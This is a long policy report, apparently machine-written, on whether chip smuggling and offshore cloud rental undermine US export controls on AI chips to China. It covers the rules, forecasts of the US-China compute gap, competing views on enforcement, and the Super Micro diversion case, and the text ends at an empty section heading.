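# Chip smuggling and overseas cloud rental: do they defeat US limits on China's AI computing power?

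## What US chip controls restrict, and the two ways around them

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the advanced chips that developers use to train and run AI models. This policy of compute denial aims to keep Chinese companies short of computing power, or compute, and so limit the AI systems they can build for civilian and military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

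Chinese firms have found two ways around the rules. Some buy chips that smugglers bring in through third countries. Others rent time on chips in data centres outside China, which was generally legal until BIS issued a new rule in November 2026.

### Why AI needs special chips, and why China is short of them

Training a large AI model mostly means multiplying huge tables of numbers for weeks or months. A graphics processing unit (GPU) can do thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. GPUs made for data centres also have very fast memory and links that let thousands of chips work on a single model. Running a finished model takes the same kind of hardware.

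Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of these chips. Other chips are usually compared with its H100, launched in 2022. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. Both belong to the Hopper generation. The B200, from the next generation, Blackwell, is faster.

Nvidia designs these chips, and the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC makes them. Producing circuits this fine at a reasonable cost requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. The Dutch company ASML sells these machines, but the Dutch government does not let it ship them to China. Chinese factories use older machines and repeated exposures instead, which takes longer and spoils more chips. The US also restricts chipmaking equipment, and it tightened those limits in December 2024 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements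 to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The research firm SemiAnalysis concluded in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that US rules had slowed Chinese progress but left loopholes that companies routinely exploited. For example, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, got past TSMC's weak customer checks.

China makes AI chips, but too few of them. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo by Tang and Tran (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that US policy at the start of 2026 would let Chinese buyers have just under a million H200s. Researchers expected Chinese factories to produce less than half that many comparable chips that year. Tang and Tran also report that the H200 is generally thought to beat Huawei's Ascend chips on software, networking in large clusters and performance per watt, though careful tuning narrows the gap.

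### Two units: TPP and the H100-equivalent

Regulators and researchers use different units to compare chip speeds. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits that represent each number. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process, so a chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the bit length cancels that difference.

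An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. (Nvidia's data sheet advertises twice that speed, but the higher figure assumes a shortcut that skips zeros. The export rules count only "dense" operations, without the shortcut.)

Researchers more often count in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, uses the term in its smuggling study *Diversion and resale* (2026) to mean the number of H100s that would provide the same computing capacity, measured in dense 8-bit operations per second. By this measure, 400 of Nvidia's older A100s equal 126 H100e. The table gives both units for the chips that matter most here, using the makers' published speeds.

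| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500–5,000 | 36,000–40,000 | 2.3–2.5 |

Neither unit accounts for memory, whose speed often limits a chip that is answering users' questions. The H20, a chip that Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market, has faster memory than the H100, so it is worth more for running models than its 0.15 in the table suggests. For training models, it is probably not worth much more than that.

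### The controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS released the first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. They restricted chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing speed and slowed the links.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping the test of how fast chips exchange data. It set the main threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under one of the lower thresholds, 2,400. By Epoch AI's count, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent in computing power to around 220,000 H100s.

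In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 as well, which halted sales. The Trump administration reversed course in July (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). By then Beijing had its own objections, and it restricted H20 imports.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

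The largest loosening of the controls involved Nvidia's H200 chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China and left the details to the Commerce Department, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out those details on January 15, 2026. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit, while Nvidia's Blackwell chips are far above it.

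The conditions are demanding, at least on paper:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
- The seller must certify that the exports will not delay US orders or take factory capacity away from US customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must list any remote users in China and seven other countries.

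TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they have to pass through the United States for the laboratory test on their way to China, and Washington charges a 25% tariff when they do. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can enforce the remaining conditions once the chips are in China, where buyers can redirect the chips and shell companies can hide who benefits.

Few of the approved chips went to China. Records released by a House committee list licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Deliveries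 to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent began in August, under import licences that Beijing granted one at a time. Each company had US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter ending October 25. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

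These figures are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases implies a price of about $25,000 for an H100, and at that price $2.4 billion buys fewer than 100,000 chips. Either Nvidia booked most of the Hong Kong stock in some other way, or the stock is smaller than Reuters was told. But both accounts suggest that by late 2026 Beijing was restricting H200-class chips more tightly than Washington was. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The US controls now have the most effect on Blackwell chips and their successors.

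### From Nvidia to a data centre, and who is liable

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them, but many more pass through intermediaries first. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the routes. Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE install the chips in complete machines, which they may sell to the final customer or to a distributor. The handful of big distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with final customers. They supply a great many resellers, mostly small and scattered around the world. A reseller then sells to the company that runs the data centre, or to a buyer that falsely claims to run one.

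Suppose a server goes down this whole chain to a buyer in Malaysia, who quietly sends it on to Shenzhen. Until November 2026, the United States required no licence to ship such a server to Malaysia unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Each sale in the chain may therefore have been legal. The buyer violates the controls by sending the server to China without a licence. Anyone earlier in the chain is liable only if they had "knowledge" that this would happen.

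In the export rules, "knowledge" includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will be so, as well as certainty. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's definitions. The test has been in the rules since 1996. It is aimed at sellers who prefer not to ask, and US law applies the same test to companies whose agents pay bribes abroad, according to a commentary published by NYU.

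In practice, this means that a seller who sees a "red flag", BIS's term for abnormal circumstances in a transaction, has to inquire. The seller also may not "self-blind" by arranging not to learn of problems. A customer with no room for the servers it has ordered would presumably be a red flag. In May 2025 BIS published a list of red flags specific to AI chips and the checks it recommends, which Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* summarises. Arnold & Porter advise their clients to identify the final user even when the buyer is an American company.

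The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations also forbid anyone to buy, sell, store, transport, finance or forward an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. This rule covers freight companies and banks that never own the chip, as well as resellers.

Foreign resellers are liable too, since in the US government's phrase "the law follows the goods", but the law is harder to enforce against them. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign firm on its own, while a criminal case needs a Justice Department indictment and then extradition. Avellar and Grunewald point out that tracing a chip through a foreign company's books may be impractical without help from that company's government. Inside China, selling a US-controlled chip is not a crime.

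US authorities can most easily punish firms at the top of the supply chain, where it is easiest to be honestly unaware of where the chips will end up. The people who do know tend to be at the bottom of the chain, abroad.

### Moving the chip, or only the data

In the Malaysian example, the chip itself crosses a border illegally. Sending a controlled chip to a destination or user other than the one declared is called diversion, and this report uses "smuggling" to mean diversion that ends in China. Estimates of its scale reach hundreds of thousands of H100 equivalents (H100e).

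The other way is to rent chips offshore. For example, a company in Shanghai signs a contract with a cloud provider, perhaps a "neocloud" (a company whose main business is renting out AI chips), that has a data centre in Malaysia. Its engineers upload their code and training data, the chips in Malaysia train the model, and the engineers download the finished model as a large file of numbers. No hardware goes to China. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the files of some advanced models, but BIS removed that control in November 2026 along with most of the rule's other provisions.

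US rules call offshore chip rental "remote access". The law treats it differently from smuggling because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS relies for its authority, covers exports, re-exports and transfers of *items*. On the usual reading, renting out time on a chip is none of these, because the chip stays where it was and its owner keeps it. In April 2026, Epoch AI still described offshore rental as "generally permitted", subject to limits on certain uses and to screening against sanctions lists.

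US limits on overseas cloud rental were narrow. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a BIS policy statement of May 2025. The statement warned that exporters might need a licence to send chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew the chips would be used to train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Training an ordinary commercial model would not have met that test.

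Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that BIS confirmed this in 2026 guidance because the collapse of the AI Diffusion Rule had left exporters unsure whether the requirement still applied. Under the H200 rule of January 2026, BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for Chinese-owned firms abroad. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary was therefore unlikely to get a licence to buy H200s for its own building, but it could rent the same chips from a nearby data centre.

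Many in Washington regarded this as a loophole. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control authority to cloud computing. Its supporters on the House Select Committee on China said the bill clarified that the law already covered the cloud, though the need to clarify suggests the point was open to dispute. In its November 2026 rule, BIS instead attached new conditions to the export of the chips themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

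Smuggling and cloud rental also differ in how much control remains over the chips, which matters for any remedy. Once a smuggled chip is running in China, the United States can do little to recover it or monitor its use. A rented chip stays with a provider that meters its use for billing and can, in principle, cut off a customer at any time. Chinese firms have reason to dislike renting. Tang and Tran observe that owning hardware can be cheaper and leaves a company less exposed to the next change of policy.

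## Forecasts of a lasting compute gap, and three views of the leaks

How serious a leak of a given size is depends on what people expected the controls to achieve. Since 2023, researchers and AI companies have forecast how much compute China would have under the controls. They assumed very different amounts of smuggling, and some did not consider offshore rental.

### What the forecasters predicted, and how much leakage they assumed

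The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an early estimate of chip smuggling in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (October 2023), when there was little smuggling to count. CNAS's best guess was that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China in 2023, and that independent entrepreneurs were behind most of the trade.

CNAS expected chip smuggling to grow. The controls set a fixed performance limit while the best chips kept improving, so each year the legal chips would fall further behind, and smugglers would find more of the better ones on sale abroad. CNAS forecast that people linked to China could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they made a serious effort. Its simulations gave a much wider range of hundreds to hundreds of thousands. The top of that range was about 4% of the AI chips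 that CNAS expected the world to make in 2025.

The same paper proposed that smuggling tens or hundreds of chips a year would be tolerable. Training a leading model took thousands or even tens of thousands of chips at the time, and China would need enough for several labs to keep pace. CNAS therefore wanted the annual flow to stay well below the needs of a single lab. Its own forecast for a determined smuggling effort was roughly a hundred times the tolerable level. That level is also out of date, because by early 2025 the largest training clusters had 100,000 chips or more, and a few hundred extra H100s would not have helped a lab much in matching them.

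*Situational Awareness*, one of the best-known forecasts of this period, did not predict a lasting compute gap. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that China had a clear path to competing with the United States. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he called that "enough". He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B gave a half to a third as much performance per dollar as an equivalent Nvidia chip.

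Aschenbrenner thought China could absorb the extra cost because chip manufacturing is a small part of a data centre's cost. Making the chip, its memory and its packaging comes to less than 20% of Nvidia's price, and chips are 50–60% of the cost of a data centre. On those figures, tripling the manufacturing cost would make the data centre less than a quarter more expensive, provided the chip seller kept its profit the same.

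He expected electric power to be the tighter limit on the largest clusters. China has the advantage there, having added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. The leak he worried about was theft. He thought that American labs' better algorithms might soon help as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and that Chinese spies could easily steal those algorithms or a finished model. His argument does not involve smuggled chips, but it does require Chinese factories to make 7-nanometre chips in very large numbers. He called their capacity to do so "a critical open question".

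Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the case for a lasting gap in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks, and people were asking whether the controls had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have that many chips. If China did too, the world would be "bipolar"; otherwise it would be "unipolar" for at least a while, and the United States might use its AI to build still better AI and make a temporary lead durable.

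This forecast allows for a fair amount of smuggling. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips, which had cost about $1 billion, and Amodei did not believe the controls were ever meant to stop "a few tens of thousands of chips". He thought smuggling could not grow to the scale that mattered, because people can hide $1 billion of trade but $10 billion is hard to hide, and a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. These arguments concern hardware that crosses a border, and Amodei does not discuss offshore rental, where nobody has to hide or move anything.

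*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, includes both chip smuggling and overseas cloud rental in its figures. In its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (2025), Romeo Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, with China's share staying at about 12%.

Dean assumed that the United States would keep enforcing its controls poorly and that smugglers would continue to supply Chinese firms with significant quantities of chips. He also assumed that China uses about half of the compute owned outside the United States and China, because so much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore. He did not try to separate the chips that Chinese firms rent there from those that smugglers later take to China.

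Dean estimates China's share of the world's compute use at the end of 2024 by adding the 9% that its four biggest internet companies own to half of the other countries' 9%, which gives about 14%. By 2027 the two shares fall to 8% and 5%, so the same calculation would give 10.5%, but Dean puts China's use at about 13%. Smuggled chips held by other Chinese firms presumably make up the difference.

His count also leaves out the H20 because he includes only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000. China legally imported about 220,000 H100e of H20s, equal to about 2% of his world total for early 2025.

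The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gave slightly different shares in a follow-up essay, *Why America Wins*. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%. It expected the five-to-one US-China ratio to hold through 2027 and smugglers to do about as well as before. Chinese companies were spending roughly a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025, and the group tentatively estimated that the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for them. A quarter of the money at 1.6 times the price buys about 16% as much compute, so new purchases would keep the gap at around six to one.

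Even so, the scenario has China only three to six months behind through 2028. The AI Futures Project thinks the compute in a single project matters more than the national total. In its scenario, China pools 10% of the world's compute in one national effort, while the largest American project has 15–20%. The American lead shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 if enforcement stays weak, but could last until 2035 or longer if enforcement becomes strong.

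Anthropic's forecast *2028* (May 2026) depends on the leaks even more directly. It describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has cut back smuggling, offshore rental and "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a rival's), and American models are 12–24 months ahead. In the other, Washington has left these routes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

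Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it strengthened its restrictions. That figure is a projection of how much compute each side could use, while the AI Futures Project's five-to-one ratio is an estimate of who had the chips in 2024, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the leaks.

### The view that the controls bind and the leaks are a cost

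Many supporters of the controls accept that chips leak but think the policy works anyway. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* quotes Sanders, who calls the controls "still effective" even at the present level of smuggling. He says they impose "a large differential cost" on Chinese AI development and make the chips much harder for adversaries to get.

Much of the evidence for this view concerns Chinese factories. If Huawei could supply what China needs, Chinese AI companies would not need smuggled chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, tested whether it could, using assumptions that favored Huawei. It assumed that the company would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, the computing power of Huawei's output would equal only about 5%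 of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls even though Huawei's chip production grows fivefold, because Nvidia's output grows faster.

A September 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is similar, at less than 4% in 2026 and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. So far, the answer to Aschenbrenner's open question favours the controls. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, makes the same comparison in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He was answering Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who had said China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking.

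Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's is an incomplete measure of the compute gap because it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which widen the American lead. It also leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented, which are most of what they use. CNAS found in 2025 that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. Access to Nvidia chips is why China can have 12–15% of the world's compute while Huawei makes so few chips.

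According to David Feith, in a paper for the Hudson Institute, executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said in public that a lack of advanced chips holds them back more than anything else. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting US chips "huge, really huge". These companies would have less to complain about if smuggling and offshore rental easily made up for the shortage. Executives who want Washington to relax the controls also gain little by saying how much the controls hurt, which makes their statements more believable. However, a chip shortage is also a convenient excuse for a company that has fallen behind.

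Amodei cites DeepSeek's own chips as support for his view. SemiAnalysis reported a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s, of which only the H100s had never been legal to sell to China. Amodei reasons that if the controls had always had loopholes, DeepSeek would probably have had only top-of-the-line H100s. This is weak evidence, because a company that could easily get both H100s and H20s might well buy some H20s to run finished models.

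The AI Futures Project says that DeepSeek succeeded because it bought many chips just before the controls took effect, and that its successors will not be able to do the same.

A higher price for compute matters only if Chinese labs cannot make up for it in other ways. The AI Futures Project doubts that China's supply of engineers could do so, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, a thousandfold increase in the number of top-level researchers, with no extra compute, makes progress only 25 times faster. It supposes that China might eventually have two to four times as much talent as the United States, which would speed up progress very little in this model. Nobody can yet check the model against experience. Distillation may be a better substitute for compute than talent is, and Anthropic names it as one of the main reasons that Chinese labs have stayed close.

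### The view that enforcement can repair the controls

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks the leaks have done more damage than that. In *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception*, he writes that the United States needs to "strengthen, not weaken" its chip controls, starting with smuggling, if it is serious about outcompeting China. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which he wrote with Tim Fist, concludes that smuggling has probably reached a scale that "significantly undermines" the controls. Their median estimate was that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024.

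Grunewald also holds that the controls bind, and the two positions are consistent. Smuggling is profitable only because Chinese buyers want American chips and cannot get enough of them legally. If Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful, there would be no smuggling and no point in better enforcement. Feith also holds both views. He calls compute China's "principal chokepoint" in AI, but says that the American advantage "is not self-executing" and that policy and enforcement have drifted. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that success depends on the United States preventing large-scale smuggling and stopping Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC from offering a viable alternative.

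People who hold this view are hopeful because the United States has spent so little on enforcement. CNAS estimates that smugglers in three cases reported by the press made about $140 million in profit, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all export controls. CNAS supported a White House request to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million. It also proposed that exporters notify BIS whenever a controlled chip changes hands abroad, and that chip designers add software to verify where chips are.

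It also proposes paying whistleblowers. The model is a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Informants receive 10–30% of a penalty, so their tips have led to penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. CNAS expects penalties to cover the cost of better chip enforcement too. That may be optimistic, since the people who knowingly send chips to China are mostly abroad, where fines are hard to collect. Rewards could work better there than fines, because an employee of a foreign reseller might have good reason to claim one.

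Finding out whether large-scale smuggling is going on need not be expensive. In its 2023 paper, CNAS proposed that BIS keep a register of exported chips and inspect a random sample. Suppose that *S* chips are abroad and that *N* of them are missing. One random inspection has a probability of 1 − *N*/*S* of landing on a chip that is where it should be, and *k* inspections all do so with a probability of about (1 − *N*/*S*)^*k*. To detect the problem with probability *p*, BIS therefore needs

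*k* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*).

If 10,000 of a million chips abroad were missing, inspecting 229 chips at random would give a 90% chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. Doing that twice a year would take about 460 inspections, and CNAS put the cost of the programme at around $11 million a year. Owners could mail in the selected chips, and BIS would set a deadline too short for anyone to fetch a chip back from China.

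An inspection can show BIS that a chip is missing, but investigators still have to find out who sent it where. More chips abroad also require more inspections. CNAS estimated about 5,000 a year for ten million chips. The $57 million a year in extra funding that CNAS requested, which would cover more than the inspections, is still small compared with what is at stake if the forecasts are right. The AI Futures Project thinks "a few hundred million dollars" would be enough to win the AI race decisively.

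More recent evidence gives less reason to expect a repair to last. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, found in September that China had shown a "sustained and adaptive ability" to acquire restricted chips by exploiting gaps between jurisdictions. If buyers adapt, closing one route will divert some of the trade to others, so a single increase in funding may not be enough.

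### The view that denial cannot hold and selling is better

"All in all, the export control was a failure," Huang told reporters in Taipei in May 2025, according to RTHK's *Nvidia boss brands US chip curbs on China as 'failure'* (2025). He was complaining that the controls had created competitors, not that smugglers had defeated the controls. AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025) reports him saying that the controls gave talented and determined Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster.

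Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% at the start of the Biden administration to 50%. The company had also just announced a $5.5 billion write-down of its inventory after Washington began to require licences for sales to China (Dyos 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). Huang was speaking for a company that wanted to sell more chips, and a policy that forbids it to sell its best products would be expected to reduce its market share somewhat. But CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* points out that chip companies pay for their research out of revenue, so the controls may slow the American industry as well as the Chinese one.

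The same CSIS paper gives a practical reason to think that denial will fail. Chips are small, easy to conceal and made by the millions. Controls may work on chipmaking machines, though, because they are heavy, come in small lots and need expert installation and maintenance. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also predicts that export controls alone "will largely fail" to slow Chinese AI, and not only because of smuggling. Neither paper makes Huang's case, since the CSIS paper says controls on machines may work and the Chatham House paper objects to relying on export controls alone.

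Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argued more directly for selling, defending the decision to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. It said strict controls may be justified if AI is about to become vastly more capable than people, because even a short lead could then be decisive. Otherwise, the controls may be ineffective and shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market for little gain. The article considered the second case more likely because AI progress seemed to have reached a plateau.

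That premise was soon outdated. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, and the Firefox browser's developers used it to help fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. But the conditional argument still holds. Someone who thinks a lead of a few months will never matter much has less reason to make sacrifices for one.

Critics of the controls also point to China's drive to make its own chips. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies aiming for more than 70% self-sufficiency, according to The Cipher Brief. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls. The controls may still have strengthened that existing effort, but so far it has not produced enough chips to confirm Huang's warning.

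CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that after Washington approved H200 sales to China, the Chinese government urged companies to avoid US chips "unless absolutely necessary". Huang could fairly say that the controls made Beijing distrust American suppliers. But if so, lifting the controls will not restore Nvidia's old market share or keep China dependent on its chips.

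### Four questions that divide them

People disagree about how many chips leak and how many would be too many. In 2023 CNAS put the threshold at hundreds a year, while Amodei put it at millions in total. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025 falls between the two, so people can accept the same number and still disagree about whether the controls are working. The estimates also cover different kinds of chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an estimate of more than a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips that reached China through grey markets. It adds more than two million chips that Huawei allegedly obtained from TSMC through front companies. Nvidia could legally sell some of its downgraded models to China for much of that time, and the TSMC chips allegedly came from orders placed with the manufacturer, not from resellers.

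The forecasts are less useful for estimating how much compute Chinese firms rent abroad. Among these forecasts, only Dean's assumption about Malaysia and Singapore gives a figure, and that figure includes smuggled chips. Not everyone considers rental a leak. Anthropic wants to close the route, but Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue in a CNAS commentary, *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, that selling chips outright reduces the American lead for little benefit.

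The effect of smuggling and rental on the compute gap depends on whether one compares the two countries or their largest AI projects. Suppose smuggling and rental gave China another 5% of the world's compute, taken from third countries, on top of the 15% that the AI Futures Project forecasts. The United States would still have almost four times as much as China. But if China put all of the extra compute into its national project, that project would have 15% of the world's compute, as much as the largest American project at the low end of the forecast. The choice between these measures illustrates the warning in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that policy may drift without well-defined measures of success.

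Finally, they disagree about whether anyone can close the leaks. Stopping every smuggled chip is probably impossible, as CSIS argues, but the controls could still work if enforcement kept the flow small compared with what Chinese labs need. With offshore rental, the provider knows where its chips are, so the government's difficulties are getting the legal authority to act and finding out who the customer really is.

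## How chips reach China through third countries: the court cases and investigations

Most of what the public knows about chip smuggling comes from American criminal cases and from reporters who found the chips on sale in China. An indictment contains only accusations. A guilty plea is stronger evidence, but it covers only what one person did. Sellers who talk to reporters may exaggerate. In the largest case, which concerns $2.5 billion worth of servers, one defendant has pleaded guilty and no jury has yet heard the evidence.

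### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds servers that contain Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to send its servers to China without a licence. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company in 1993 and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

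The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the route prosecutors allege. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Meanwhile, the defendants and Company-1's executives gave Super Micro false records that showed Company-1 as the final user.

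Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in this way in 2024 and 2025. Most headlines use that figure, but prosecutors have not said that all of those servers reached China. They give a firm number only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth went there. They also allege that Company-1 had no room to store or use so many machines and that "most" of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China.

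Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, which works out to roughly $31,000 a chip. At that price, the $510 million would have bought about 16,000 chips, and they would have gone to China in about three weeks. CNAS's best guess for all of 2023 was that a few thousand chips at most were smuggled into China.

The dates fit the idea that tighter controls increase smuggling. According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, when BIS tightened its controls. The $510 million worth of shipments came just after Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025. But the B200 was also becoming available that spring, and Chinese buyers would have wanted it even if H20 sales had continued.

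### The replica servers

Prosecutors say the defendants deceived Super Micro's compliance team with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working physical copies. In August 2025, Super Micro's auditors visited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented and saw the copies, but the real servers had already left for China.

When the Commerce Department came to inspect in December 2025, the conspirators reused some of the copies. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing them. The two men removed labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, put them on the copies and their boxes, and packed the copies in Super Micro's packaging. Sun also made false statements to the department's officer, according to the indictment. Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

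Anyone who tried to switch on one of the fake servers would have discovered that it was fake. They were good enough to fool a visitor who only counted boxes and read serial numbers, which suggests that both sets of inspectors were expected to do little more than that. Somebody also had to pay for thousands of these fakes, which suggests that the trade was worth a lot to the people in it.

American authorities suspected Company-1 well before they charged anyone. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the company long before the indictment. Investigators may well be working on other cases that are not yet public.

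### Pleas and trials so far

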